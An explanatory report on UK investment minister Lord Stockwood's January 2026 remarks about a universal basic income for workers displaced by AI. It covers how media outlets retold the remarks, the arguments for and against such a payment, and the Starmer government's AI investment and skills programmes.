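# Lord Stockwood, universal basic income and AI job losses in Britain

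## What Lord Stockwood said in January 2026

A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment from the state to every individual, with no means test and no requirement to work or look for work. In late January 2026 Jason Stockwood, a Labour peer who was then the United Kingdom's investment minister, told the Financial Times that people in government were talking about UBI as a way to support workers who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence (AI). UBI was not official policy, and Stockwood announced no scheme. He left office in July 2026, when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer's ministers.

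Outlets in Britain and abroad reported the remark within days, some of them as a plan. Stockwood's wording leaves it unclear which idea he meant, and people need to know that before they can argue about its cost or merits.

### The interview

The Financial Times report, *Universal basic income needed to cushion blow from AI job losses*, is based on a few quoted phrases. Stockwood expected "bumpy" changes to society and said there would have to be "some sort of concessionary arrangement" for "jobs that go immediately". He said government would have to "think really carefully about how we soft-land those industries", meaning those that AI makes disappear. He suggested "some sort of" UBI and "some sort of life-long mechanism as well so people can retrain".

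Stockwood used the phrase "some sort of" three times, once for each thing he suggested. He seems to have been thinking aloud about a kind of help, with no particular design in mind. He said there would have to be a concessionary arrangement, then suggested UBI as a candidate for it, alongside retraining. The headline's claim that UBI was "needed" is a defensible reading of a sentence that began with "undoubtedly", but it is firmer than what he said.

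The exact wording of the retraining half is uncertain. The Financial Times and O'Donnell (2026), in *Universal basic income backed by Labour minister* for the broadcaster GB News, have "life-long mechanism". Rogelberg (2026), in *Musk’s fantasy for a future where work is optional* for the American business magazine Fortune, has "lifelong learning mechanism", and HRreview's *Universal basic income discussed as AI raises job-loss fears* also includes the word "learning". A lifelong learning mechanism is an education policy, perhaps an entitlement to courses at any age, while a lifelong mechanism could be almost anything. Eastern Eye's *UK may consider universal basic income as AI disrupts jobs* paraphrased the phrase as a "lifelong support mechanism", which sounds more like income. Since Stockwood finished the thought with "so people can retrain", the version with "learning" is probably closer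 to what he meant, whether or not he said the word.

Stockwood made the claim about the rest of government separately, and only because the reporter asked. The Financial Times paraphrased the question, which was whether other government colleagues were considering the need for UBI. He replied that "people are definitely talking about it".

That answer is weaker than a yes. The reporter had asked about colleagues considering a need, but Stockwood spoke only of "people" talking, and they might be Cabinet ministers, officials, or advisers chatting after a meeting. His reply is decent evidence that conversations had taken place and that he knew of them, but no evidence that a department had costed a scheme or that anybody senior favoured one. The newspaper's opening sentence went somewhat further, with "talks within government about introducing a universal basic income". That wording suggests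 a process with an agenda, whereas Stockwood's reply could describe informal conversations. The article did state plainly that UBI was not official policy.

The Financial Times recalled Stockwood's earlier suggestion that technology companies could pay a windfall levy, a special tax on unusually large profits, to fund UBI. He had also argued for a wealth tax. According to Eastern Eye, he said he had not repeated that call since joining the government, though he still criticised rich people who concentrate on paying as little tax as possible. He backed Starmer to lead Labour into the next election and, as O'Donnell reported, called Burnham "brilliant" but added that "what we need now is stability".

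Most of the reports place two other politicians' warnings about who would suffer close to Stockwood's words. Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, had spoken that month of a possible "new era of mass unemployment". Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, had named entry-level roles in finance and law as an early concern. Eastern Eye condensed these warnings into a bullet point that London and the finance sector were "seen as highly exposed". It named no speaker and put the bullet point directly beneath a headline about the investment minister, so a hurried reader would credit the claim to Stockwood. His own quoted remarks don't name any city or industry.

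### The minister

Stockwood came to government from technology companies. His official biography, *Lord Stockwood*, lists leadership and board roles at the insurance broker Simply Business, the dating site Match.com and the travel firms Skyscanner and lastminute.com. He also invested in more than 100 early-stage technology companies, according to City AM's *Investment minister Jason Stockwood*, an October 2025 interview. In 2017 he led the sale of Simply Business to the American insurer Travelers for $490 million. He later bought a stake in Grimsby Town, the football club of the Lincolnshire port where he grew up. He co-owns the club and used to chair it.

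O'Donnell described Lord Stockwood's childhood on a Grimsby council estate with a single mother whose several jobs included debt collection and shifts on the docks. "Welfare state, free school meals, free university", he told City AM, explaining why he had always held Labour values. He also co-founded a charity, Our Future, that works to renew post-industrial towns. Grimsby's fishing trade had shrunk badly, so the phrase about industries that go away may have a concrete meaning for someone from there.

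Starmer appointed Stockwood in the September 2025 reshuffle, a few months after Stockwood lost the Greater Lincolnshire mayoral election as Labour's candidate. The official notice, *Ministerial appointments* (2025), announced his appointment as minister of state for investment, jointly in the Department for Business and Trade and the Treasury, and a life peerage, which gave him a seat in the House of Lords. He took office on 6 September, succeeding Poppy Gustafsson, the former chief executive of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, who had resigned after less than a year.

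Stockwood gave two accounts of why he took the job. In October, when he first explained himself in public, he told City AM that he had been "moaning" about the lack of politicians with real business experience, and that the prime minister's side "called my bluff and offered me a job". That interview covered regional investment, energy prices and the country's need for some optimism, but not jobs lost to AI. In January he told the Financial Times that one of his motives had been to make sure steps were under way to prepare society and the workforce for rapid change, which is compatible with his earlier account.

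Basic income was not part of Stockwood's brief. The government's page for his post, *Minister of State (Minister for Investment)*, lists his responsibilities as the Office for Investment, investor relations, investment events, investment delivery and the board of GREAT, the campaign that promotes Britain abroad. The Department for Work and Pensions, which Pat McFadden had taken over in the same reshuffle, was responsible for benefits. Stockwood also worked in the Treasury, which would have to find the money for any basic income, so he was reasonably placed to hear what colleagues were discussing, but he would not have designed a payment or answered for it in Parliament.

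His term ended on 21 July 2026, and *Ministerial Appointments* (2026) includes him among the ministers who left the government. McFadden kept his post.

### A universal payment or a targeted one

The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN), an international group of researchers and advocates, gives a standard definition in *About basic income*. Each of the definition's five parts excludes something that people often call a basic income.

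- The payment is periodic, for example monthly. A one-off grant does not count.
- It comes in cash, so the recipient decides what to spend it on. Vouchers, food parcels and free services fall outside the definition.
- It goes to individuals, and not to households.
- It is universal: everybody gets it.
- It is unconditional. The state applies no means test and does not require anyone to work or to show that they are willing to.

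Britain's main working-age benefit, Universal Credit, is regular and comes mostly in cash, but it differs on the other three points. It is means-tested, so the state pays it only to people whose income and savings fall below certain limits. According to Citizens Advice's *Check who can claim Universal Credit*, a claimant must usually have £16,000 or less in savings and investments, and people who live with a partner must claim jointly. The amount then depends on both partners' incomes, as the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *Universal credit* explains. In most cases the claimant must also accept a "claimant commitment", which the government's guide for couples, *Universal Credit*, describes as a record of the responsibilities a person has accepted in return for the money and the consequences of not meeting them. For someone out of work, those responsibilities usually include looking for a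 job.

An office worker with £20,000 in the bank and a partner on a good salary will usually get no Universal Credit if she loses her job to software, because the savings alone rule her out. Under a UBI she would keep receiving the same payment she got while working, and so would her partner and her former boss.

A third possibility is a payment only for people who lose their jobs to AI, starting when they lose them. Even if it were regular, in cash, paid to individuals and free of any duty to look for work, it would not be universal. Unlike a UBI, it would also require someone to decide whether AI caused each job loss. If the office worker's colleague lost his job in the same month because the firm had closed a branch, someone would have to rule that AI caused her redundancy but not his.

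| | Universal basic income | Universal Credit | Payment for workers displaced by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets it | Everybody | Mostly working-age people with low incomes and limited savings | People who have lost a job to AI |
| Whose circumstances count | Nobody's | The claimant's and any partner's | The worker's, and the reason the job went |
| Duty to seek work or retrain | None | Usually | Depends on the design |
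| What happens when a job goes | The payment stays the same | A payment may start or rise | The payment starts |

Researchers call payments of this third sort "guaranteed income" when they carry no conditions. Stanford Basic Income Lab's *What is Basic Income* defines guaranteed income as an unconditional, periodic cash payment to specific residents within a community, whereas UBI goes to all members. A list of defining characteristics from Stanford, adapted from a 2019 article by Juliana Bidadanure, describes a universal payment as "not targeted to a specific population". A payment only to workers displaced by AI, meaning people whose tasks a machine or program has taken over, would be targeted in this way.

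Much of Stockwood's language fits a targeted payment. He tied the "concessionary arrangement" to jobs that go immediately, and the soft landing to industries that go away. In British usage, a concession generally applies to a particular group, as with cheaper bus fares for pensioners. A soft landing is also temporary, whereas a UBI continues indefinitely. The Financial Times understood him similarly, describing the payment in its opening sentence as support for workers in the industries that AI seemed likely to wipe out.

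On the other hand, he does seem to have used the term UBI himself. The Financial Times prints "universal basic income" in square brackets inside the quotation, which usually means an editor has spelled something out, and Rogelberg and HRreview both report him saying "UBI". He had already connected UBI with a tax on technology companies before he became a minister. It is also coherent to want a payment for everyone because of what AI will do to some people. A government might prefer a universal payment, if only to avoid having to decide which redundancies AI had caused.

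Lord Stockwood's words fit a targeted scheme slightly better than a universal one, but "some sort of UBI" is too vague to show which he meant, and nothing else in the published exchange makes it clear. A universal scheme would pay tens of millions of people every month whether or not AI had affected their work, while a targeted one would pay only those who had lost their jobs to AI.

### How other outlets retold it

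Few retellings mentioned this ambiguity. They differed on how far along the government was, and on this point some departed considerably from the quotations.

The careful reports presented UBI as an idea under discussion rather than a plan. HRreview wrote that people in government were talking about it, which is almost exactly what Stockwood said, although "he added" makes it sound as if he raised the subject himself, when he was answering a question. Eastern Eye included the question and summed up the position as "discussed, not adopted". Its opening line, that the UK "could one day consider" a UBI, if anything understates the position, since Stockwood said people were already discussing it. Digital Watch's *UK minister signals interest in universal basic income* attributed the interest only to the minister, which the quotations support. eWeek's *Universal Basic Income Could Help Cushion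 UK Workers From AI Job Losses* said the UK "could consider introducing" a UBI, which is vague enough to be accurate.

Others attributed the discussions to the government itself rather than to people in government. On the morning of 29 January, O'Donnell wrote that Stockwood had confirmed that the Government was "actively discussing the introduction of the benefit". Three days later, Rogelberg wrote that the government was "weighing the introduction" of a UBI. The difference matters in Britain because ministers share collective responsibility for what the government decides, so reporting that the Government is discussing a measure implies that the matter has reached some official forum. Stockwood never said that, and he said nothing to support the word "actively".

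The headlines on those two articles described him as backing a UBI and calling for one. "Backed" is defensible, because he spoke favourably of the idea. "Calls for" is harder to defend, because he said "some sort of" and proposed retraining alongside it. Share Radio (2026) went further in a commentary, writing that Stockwood had made clear his view that UBI could be the solution to the era of mass unemployment that Khan had warned about. This combines Stockwood's remedy with Khan's forecast. In his quoted remarks, Stockwood predicted a bumpy transition and the loss of some industries, but not mass unemployment.

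IBTimes UK's *Musk Warned About AI Replacing Jobs, Now UK Prepares Universal Basic Income* said the government was "reportedly exploring" a UBI pilot, and headed one section "UK Prepares Universal Basic Income Pilot". No quotation from Stockwood mentions a pilot, and neither does the Financial Times report. IBTimes UK credits Fortune and says Stockwood confirmed the news to Fortune, but the Fortune piece makes clear that he was speaking to the Financial Times. Rogelberg did write about pilots, but they were American ones, 163 of them by the Stanford lab's count. IBTimes UK probably took the word from there, though it gave no source that would confirm this. Its headline also changed Stockwood's "soft-land" to "soft launch", which made it appear that Britain was preparing to introduce job losses.

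The worst distortion came from an AI news site. Its article, *UK Investment Minister Proposes Universal Basic Income* (2026), said Stockwood made the remarks at a briefing and attributed several polished sentences to him, including one saying UBI was becoming a "practical necessity". Those sentences appear in none of the other accounts and sound nothing like the hedged phrases in the Financial Times, so they should not be treated as his. They are also easier to repeat because they contain a definite proposal, which the real interview did not.

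## The case for a basic income when AI takes jobs

In the published interview Stockwood named UBI as a remedy but barely argued for it. Economists, campaigners and a few Labour members have made the argument at more length. Their reasons fit together roughly like this:

1. AI may take jobs quickly, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.
2. Unemployment insurance that depends on a work record leaves out people who are new to work and people who have been out of it for a long time.
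3. Retraining takes time, and people need an income while they do it.
4. Most of the new wealth from AI will go to the owners of companies and machines.
5. People who lose their living to a technology that enriches others deserve a share of the gains, and nobody should have to earn the right to a basic minimum.

So the state should tax those gains and pay everybody a regular income, without conditions.

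Claims 1 to 4 are empirical, but claim 5 is moral. Someone could accept the first four and still think that adults who can work should have to look for a job in return for support. The conclusion also depends on the practical assumption that a universal payment would reach people sooner than a targeted one.

### The factual claims

Supporters often begin with the speed of change. *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation* (Mureithi, 2026), written for BIEN's news page, relays the argument that earlier waves of automation took decades, that AI is changing whole categories of work much faster, and that welfare systems that assume continued employment may not cope. It supports this with the 87,000 American job cuts between January and May 2026 that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded as due to AI. That figure doesn't account for any jobs AI created,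 and it covers only the United States. It is some evidence that American employers now blame AI for redundancies, but weak evidence about Britain.

Uncertainty about which jobs AI will take is probably a stronger argument for a basic income than the speed of the losses. If ministers knew that call centres would close in 2028, they could design a scheme for call-centre workers. But the heads of the large technology companies say they hope to build AI that outperforms people at every economically useful task within a decade, a claim that Susskind (2026), an economist at King's College London, discussed in a lecture that April. They may well fail, but while they are trying it is hard to list the safe occupations, and a universal payment doesn't need such a list. If the losses turn out to be small, existing benefits might be enough, so uncertainty is a better reason to prepare a payment than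 to start one immediately.

The claim about work records comes from the American debate and needs adjusting for Britain. Universal Credit does not depend on past employment, so a 22-year-old who has never had a job can usually claim it if she has little money. But it can exclude people who have savings or a well-paid partner.

Stockwood's remarks come closest to an argument on retraining, since he mentioned UBI and learning together. Most unemployed people on Universal Credit must look for work. An unconditional income would let them take a long course without having to do so, though it would not provide the course. Almeida and Ponce Bertello (2025), in *Universal basic income as a new social contract*, called UBI a promising response to automation but thought its success would depend on sustainable funding and investment in education. A grant for people who enrol would also support them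 while they study, and it would cost less than paying everybody.

Supporters of a basic income can cite the Nobel laureate Joseph Stiglitz, who warned in an interview with Fortune (2026) that AI could erode jobs and entrench inequality unless governments deliberately steered it elsewhere. He argued that firms can use AI to cut labour out of production and keep the profits, while workers and the public bear the risks of the transition. White (2025), whose book uses evidence from the digital economy to argue for a UBI, offers the internet as a precedent. Early commentators expected it to favour small, innovative companies, but large corporations benefited most. One precedent can't settle what AI will do, but it suggests that a technology can be widely available without its profits being widely shared.

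Some supporters also argue that a basic income would support demand. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi, 2026), the futurist Martin Ford points out that most consumers get their purchasing power from wages. If jobs stop providing it, something else must, or companies will be able to produce more while fewer people can afford their products. Because businesses need customers, this argument appeals to self-interest as well as fairness. But it isn't an argument for UBI in particular, since a government could also support demand by raising ordinary benefits or employing people itself.

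### Fairness and speed of delivery

The claim that people deserve a share can rest on two moral ideas, compensation for lost work or a dividend for data. Compensation would go only to people who lost work. The basic income writer Scott Santens, whom the Adam Smith Institute's *Basic income and AI-induced unemployment* quotes, calls UBI "a rightful dividend" to everyone whose data went into training large AI models. That would include people who kept their jobs, since companies used their writing too. Santens's argument therefore supports a universal payment in a way that most of the others do not. It fits a national scheme awkwardly, because the data came from all over the world and Britain would pay only people in Britain.

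The older idea is that everyone should have a minimum income regardless of who caused their hardship. Nettle (2018), in *Getting your head around the Universal Basic Income*, opens with the philosopher Bertrand Russell's proposal for a small income "sufficient for necessaries" for everyone, whether or not they work. According to the University of Bath's blog post *Basic Income* (2022), basic income assumes that everyone can and wants to contribute to society, and that poverty stops them. The preface to Standing (2019), a paper on piloting a basic income in Britain, objects to the present system, saying no one should face "capricious sanctions" that remove all their support for weeks or months. Anyone convinced by these arguments, none of which involves AI, has a reason to want a basic income even if AI destroys no jobs.

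A UBI could support redundant workers quickly if it were already running, because they would not need to make a new claim. Thompson (2020), in *Universal Basic Income as emergency measure and enduring reform*, argued during the Covid-19 pandemic for using UBI to fill gaps in welfare in a crisis. But setting up a permanent UBI is a large reform, and Hutchinson (2026), in *Towards Human Flourishing*, wants Britain to move gradually from means-tested and contributory benefits to universal payments to avoid economic shocks. A gradual transition would allow a rapid response to sudden job losses only if it started well before them.

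### Marinescu's argument and her doubts

Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Rogelberg that UBI could be a pragmatic answer to AI displacement because nobody knows how many people will lose their jobs or how long they will be out of work. American unemployment insurance requires a work history, so it may fail the long-term unemployed and members of Generation Z, who have had less time to build one and whose jobs may be especially easy to automate. An unconditional payment would reach both groups.

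Marinescu also saw a benefit in funding a basic income with a tax on technology companies and other businesses that profit from AI. The tax would slow AI adoption, which should reduce mass layoffs and give workers time to find other jobs. But slowing adoption would also reduce the gains that a government can share out. A high tax meant mainly to slow adoption might raise little money, and a government that relied on the tax to fund monthly payments would need AI companies to keep growing.

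The first of her two doubts was that payments may raise poor people's spending only modestly compared with that of people on higher incomes, because many poor people have debts or other poverty traps to deal with. This weakens Ford's argument about demand, since money used to repay debts isn't spent in shops. It does less damage to the argument from security, because clearing a debt helps the person who owed it even if it does little for local businesses.

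Her second concern was that technology billionaires, including those who now advocate a basic income, may become less willing to pay for it as they get richer. She imagined the winners later asking, "why do we have to pay for all these people's problems?" But she said "we don't yet know exactly who wins, who loses."

That last remark is an argument for acting early. People will agree to insure one another while any of them might need it, but they have less reason to agree once they know they are safe. The Future of Humanity Institute, a former research centre at Oxford, used similar reasoning in its proposal for a Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would commit in advance to share extremely large profits. The institute acknowledged that significant questions about the clause's exact content remained open. The owners of the leading AI companies can already make a good guess about whether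 they will gain or lose, however, so there may be less time to reach an easy agreement than Marinescu's remark implies.

### Stockwood's earlier statements

Stockwood's suggestion of a windfall levy is hard to trace. O'Donnell and Rogelberg both wrote that he had floated the idea of technology companies paying for UBI, but neither said where or when, or gave a rate. Both also printed an undated quotation in which he contrasted AI's potential productivity gains with the "more pernicious and near-term danger that it just embeds inequality". He feared that AI would enrich a very small elite "because they control the capital and the technologies." This concern that AI's gains would go to owners explains why he would look to technology profits to fund UBI.

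His concern about ownership long predates his ministerial job. In September 2018 he published *Reboot*, a book on automation and work, which Penguin marketed on the promise that automation need not mean layoffs. Discussing the book with Smallman for Regus Magazine, he hoped that a rethink of capitalism and work could benefit everybody "rather than concentrating capital in fewer and fewer hands". In another interview about the book, he gave CustomerThink a forecast that the richest 1 per cent would control about 64 per cent of the world's wealth by 2030.

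He was then sceptical about mass job losses. He told Smallman that he doubted an Oxford estimate that 47 per cent of jobs were highly likely to become obsolete, partly because he so often struggled to get PowerPoint presentations to work in new venues. He also wanted employers to share the gains, and didn't mention the state. Simply Business was automating its contact centre, and if revenue rose he planned to give staff there a four-day week on the same pay by 2020. They could spend the free day retraining, caring for relatives or earning money elsewhere. The plan was a small private version of what he suggested in January 2026, which was paid time to retrain, funded by automation, but it helped only people who still had a job.

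In May 2025, after his defeat in Greater Lincolnshire, Stockwood argued in the New Statesman essay *Labour's broken faith* (2025) for "progressive capitalism", meaning giving people a stake in their local economy. His example was the Lincolnshire First Fund, a campaign commitment to raise an extra £1 billion from pension funds and private investors and return at least part of the dividends to the community. "Not redistribution, but reinvestment", he wrote. The essay mentions neither UBI nor AI. A levy that turns company profits into cash for everyone is redistribution, so he either saw the two policies as complementary or changed his emphasis. From 2018 onwards he consistently wanted to spread the rewards of ownership, but his view of how many jobs technology would remove seems to have changed a good deal.

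### What British advocates propose

British campaigners mostly came to basic income through poverty and health, and AI has given them another argument. Probably the most productive of them is the Common Sense Policy Group, a think tank at Northumbria University. Its annual report, *A Common Sense Review of 2025* (2026), describes basic income as cash for "almost everyone", whatever they earn and whether or not they work. The group's largest study at the university, with £800,000 of public health research funding, models how such a payment would affect health and the economy. Other projects look at basic income for farmers and for workers in the move to net zero.

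The same group has some evidence on whether the public shares the moral premise. It ran what it calls the first British conjoint experiment on welfare preferences, in which people choose between packages that differ in several features at once and researchers work out which features sway them. The group found that respondents consistently preferred fewer conditions on welfare, though this does not show that they want none. The method is better than asking people whether they like the idea, but the group campaigns for an unconditional payment, so others should repeat the experiment before anyone relies heavily on the result.

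The group's most developed plan for testing the policy is a "targeted" pilot in Greater Manchester, which Johnson, Duffy and colleagues (2025) proposed while Burnham was mayor there. They published the proposal with the Basic Income Research Group and the UBI Lab Network, which brings together local campaign groups. They argued that a basic income was more feasible and more popular than higher Universal Credit or a minimum income guarantee, which tops up people's incomes to a set level.

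The think tank Autonomy and Northumbria University had earlier proposed two basic income pilots, in Jarrow in north-east England and East Finchley in London. LabourList's *Basic income is our generation's NHS. Labour needs to get on board* called them "micro-pilots". Each would have 15 participants, according to Northumbria University's *How universal basic income's impact on people's finances* (2023). Big Issue's *We must trust our universal basic instinct* reported that participants would receive £1,600 a month for two years. That is £19,200 a year each, or about £1.15 million for all 30 people over the two years. Big Issue described the trial as already "launched", but the LabourList article described plans and urged the Labour Party to commit itself again to trials. The stated aims were to improve financial security and health, and neither pilot was a test of what happens when AI takes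 jobs.

Spear (2026), in *Universal Credit fails both as a safety net and as a gateway*, proposes abolishing Universal Credit and the tax-free allowance, the amount people can earn before paying income tax, and giving all UK citizens a "Universal Basic Allowance" instead. This is particularly attractive when jobs disappear, because a cash allowance would keep its value after a redundancy, whereas a tax-free allowance is worth nothing to a person with no income to tax. Restricting it to citizens would leave out many foreign workers who live in Britain and could also lose their jobs to AI.

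A Just Society, a group writing for Lib Dem Voice, proposes an unconditional income floor, universal services and an annual levy on large fortunes. The levy would start at 1 per cent for fortunes above £5 million, rise to 2 per cent at £10 million and reach 3 per cent for billionaires. The group would spend the proceeds on things other than the income floor, including child poverty, care and a £10,000 "citizens' inheritance" for young adults.

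Hutchinson, a Labour member who works as an AI product manager, makes the most direct British case for UBI as a response to AI. He argues that if the state guaranteed people's livelihoods, automation would free them to care for parents, help a charity or start a business. He acknowledges that the new system would cost more in the short to medium term, and that the tax system would have to counteract the regressive effect of paying rich and poor alike. He calls for work on UBI to start, but his article gives no payment level or timetable.

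BIEN's news page has carried another variant, an "automation dividend". A government would tax part of the productivity gains from AI to help fund an income floor for workers displaced by it. That would be a targeted payment, not a UBI. Supporters quite often switch between the two, much as Stockwood did.

### What Amodei and Musk mean

Executives at AI companies have brought the idea more publicity than any British campaigner, but their proposals depend on predictions about AI that haven't yet come true. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay in the week of Stockwood's interview warning of an "unusually painful" effect on the labour market. He described AI as "a general labor substitute for humans" rather than a technology that replaces specific jobs. If he is right, retraining offers workers less protection than it used to, because AI may also become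 able to do the jobs they retrain for. Amodei knows the technology unusually well, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing it is powerful.

Amodei's support for income payments came later and was conditional. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quoted another of his essays that July. In it, he wrote that if displacement were large and permanently reduced the demand for labour, it would probably be necessary to provide "long-term income support for a significant fraction of the labor force". He said governments could finance "mechanisms such as universal basic income" by taxing relevant companies or raising capital gains tax, the tax on profits from selling assets. Support for a fraction of the workforce is narrower than UBI, which he offers as one possible mechanism. A campaigner who wants a basic income because of poverty today would not accept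 his condition. His position is closer to Stockwood's than to the Common Sense Policy Group's.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, goes further. He predicts that AI and robotics will make work optional in under 20 years, perhaps in as little as 10, and that people will receive a "universal high income". He envisages a comfortable standard of living for everyone once wages no longer matter, whereas a basic income is a minimum that people can add to by working. He has also said that money will become irrelevant, so it is unclear what the income would consist of. Rogelberg noted that Musk had said little else about how it would work.

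Musk expects robots to create the abundance, so his version does not obviously need the levy Stockwood suggested. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) found that many of the richest people in technology also favour "shared abundance" over wealth taxes. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a longtime advocate of basic income, has moved towards giving people a stake in AI itself.

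## The Starmer government's case for AI investment and retraining

Starmer's government also expected AI to take some jobs, but its official response was to invest in AI and train people to work with it. Ministers argued that Britain lacks computing capacity and has a long-standing productivity problem, that investment in AI can help with both, and that most workers will adapt with training. If they are right, most people who lose a job to AI will find another, and Britain has little need for a permanent income for everybody.

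### Computing capacity and productivity

The policy began in January 2025, when the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published 50 recommendations by the entrepreneur Matt Clifford. Starmer committed to all of them that day, according to the UK government's *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025).

DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) begins with "compute", the processing power that companies need to train and run AI models. Clifford recommended that the public sector control a small share of Britain's computing capacity for research and emergencies, that private companies build a larger share in Britain, and that Britain have access to further capacity in friendly countries.

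Clifford argued that the location of data centres matters, even though British firms can already rent AI that runs in the United States, because data centres bring jobs, investment and new AI businesses, and because people learn by working with the machines. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister at DSIT, put more weight on independence. He told MPs in July 2026 that the United States had 75 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, while Britain "barely features", according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee hearing, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He argued that Britain could not build its own AI companies for the health service or national security without computing capacity in the country.

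Clifford called the investment an "asymmetric bet". If AI stops improving, Britain still gains from using today's systems. If it keeps improving, a country with no stake in it will have to live with decisions that others make. This is a reasonable argument for building data centres but a weaker one for hurrying employers into using AI, because faster adoption would also bring forward any job losses.

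The productivity argument depends on adoption. In April 2026 Baroness Lloyd, a minister at DSIT and the business department, told the House of Lords that, by an OECD estimate, widespread use of AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Over ten years that would leave productivity about 4 to 14 per cent higher than it would otherwise be. The government has used a figure of up to £140 billion a year in extra output, while Grant (2026), in *Building an AI-ready workforce*, a report for the Learning and Work Institute, puts the possible gain at up to £80 billion by 2035.

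These forecasts assume that businesses will use AI much more than they do now. Only about one British business in six was using it in mid-2025, according to a government press release reproduced in Burghes's *Free AI training for all*. The government's AI Economics Institute accepts in its prospectus that evidence of any effect on productivity, in single firms or the whole economy, "remains limited".

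### How the growth zones work

An AI growth zone is a place where the government tries to make data centres quicker and cheaper to build. In DSIT's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025), officials called the wait for a grid connection the biggest obstacle. They planned several kinds of help:

- **Grid connections.** When another project leaves the queue for electricity, developers in a zone get priority for the capacity it frees. The government can also reserve capacity for them at a particular connection point.
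- **Electricity prices.** From April 2027, if Parliament passes the necessary legislation in time, data centres in some zones will get discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The money is meant to come from savings on the grid, which at times cannot carry all of Scotland's wind power to where people need it. The government says other customers will not pay more.
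- **Planning.** National guidance will favour AI data centres, a £4.5 million team of specialists will help councils assess them, and ministers in England can take over an application.
- **Local benefits.** English councils will keep all the growth in business rates from a zone for 25 years, perhaps £5 million to £10 million a year per site. Each zone also gets up to £5 million, initially, to help local firms adopt AI.

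DSIT expected the package to cut the wait for power by up to five years and save a large 500-megawatt data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity.

Narayan told the committee that "almost none" of the money for the building was public and that planning help had supported more than £28 billion of private investment. The figure comes from the progress report, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), which also claims five zones, more than 15,000 jobs and 38 of the plan's 50 actions met. The number of actions met doesn't measure any effect on productivity or employment. The report listed getting the zones "from designation to delivery" among the work remaining, so much of the construction was still to come.

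A day earlier, Kendall (2026) had given different figures in *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg*: four zones, more than 10,000 jobs and £100 billion of investment. Her £100 billion seems to come from DSIT's estimate the previous November that its reforms might unlock "up to" that much. The progress report's £28.2 billion is therefore the safer figure.

Even on the government's figures, the zones would create one job for roughly every £1.9 million invested, because most of the money in a data centre goes on chips. The zones therefore can't replace many of the jobs that AI might remove, so the government needed new work to appear in the rest of the economy.

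Liam Byrne, the committee's chair, raised with Narayan a complaint from Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, that American companies were getting cut-price electricity. Narayan defended the zones as the foundation for everything else and said he did not want Britain to still be filling data centres with foreign chips in three to five years.

### Kendall's speech and the skills programme

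In her speech on 28 January 2026, Kendall said Britain could win the race to put AI to use. She did not want it to compete with the United States or China over the size of its data centres. She said the countries that gained most from earlier technologies were those that adopted them most widely, so she wanted Britain to adopt AI faster than any other member of the G7 group of large advanced economies.

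She said openly that "some jobs will go" and that "others will be created in their place". She never quite said that the new jobs would outnumber the old ones, though her claim that AI would create "more good jobs" is easy to hear as that promise. Clifford had been more cautious in his plan, writing only that "an unknown number" of jobs would be created, as Vickers pointed out in *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*. Her speech offered no evidence that would settle the number.

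Kendall's main practical offer was AI Skills Boost. The UK government's *PM launches national skills drive to unlock opportunities for young people*, from June 2025, set out a plan for large technology companies and other employers to help 7.5 million workers gain AI skills by 2030. Kendall raised the target to 10 million, nearly a third of the workforce, including at least 2 million in small and medium-sized businesses. She called it the biggest plan of its kind since Harold Wilson's government created the Open University.

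The comparison with the Open University makes the programme sound more substantial than it is. An Open University degree takes years, while some of the new courses take less than 20 minutes. According to the press release, they teach people to use simple AI tools for tasks such as drafting text and administration, and those who finish get a virtual badge.

This training is mostly for people who will keep their jobs. An accounts clerk who learns to write emails with a chatbot may work faster, but if her employer closes the accounts team, the badge won't qualify her as an electrician or a nurse. The lifelong retraining that Stockwood suggested sounds much more like a route into a new occupation.

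The government paid for some help of that kind, on a far smaller scale. Kendall announced £27 million for TechLocal, a scheme to help employers fill or create up to 1,000 technology jobs. Five months later, in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* (2026), she promised summer courses for school leavers with few qualifications, followed by a guaranteed apprenticeship for those who complete them. She also put an initial £20 million into an Early Careers Jobs Alliance of unions and businesses, which would look at how to redesign entry-level work.

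### Was the training enough?

Officials have measured the programme by counting courses, which makes its progress hard to judge. Patel (2026), in *AI Skills Hub risks 'copy and paste of past failure'*, reported for the education newspaper FE Week that the first million courses included some taken by the partner companies' own employees. DSIT would not give a breakdown by company or course, citing commercial sensitivity. Kendall said in June that the total had reached 1.7 million courses by April. In July a minister told the Lords that the aim was to train 10 million people and that "we have already reached 1.7 million" (Hansard, *Employment*, 2026). One person can take several courses, so the number of people trained is probably lower.

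At the pace of its first ten months, the programme would deliver its ten-millionth course during 2030. The government could report success on time without anybody knowing how many workers had learned anything useful. Patel recalled that a similar website during the pandemic counted some courses as complete once a user had looked at a page for three minutes.

The AI Skills Hub, the website where people find the courses, also drew complaints. A written answer from Lloyd, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), put its funding at £4 million and its registered learners at 55,952 by 19 March. Patel found that about 60 per cent of the more than 590 courses on the site charged a fee, although nearly all those from Microsoft, Google and Amazon were free. Sue Pember of HOLEX, a network of adult education providers, told her that the site risked being "more of a rebrand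 than a step change". Tech Policy Press' *The real cost of the UK's free AI training for all* objected that the 14 free foundation courses came only from large American organisations and trained people on those organisations' products. When a peer raised the fees in July, the minister agreed to look at the quality of the courses.

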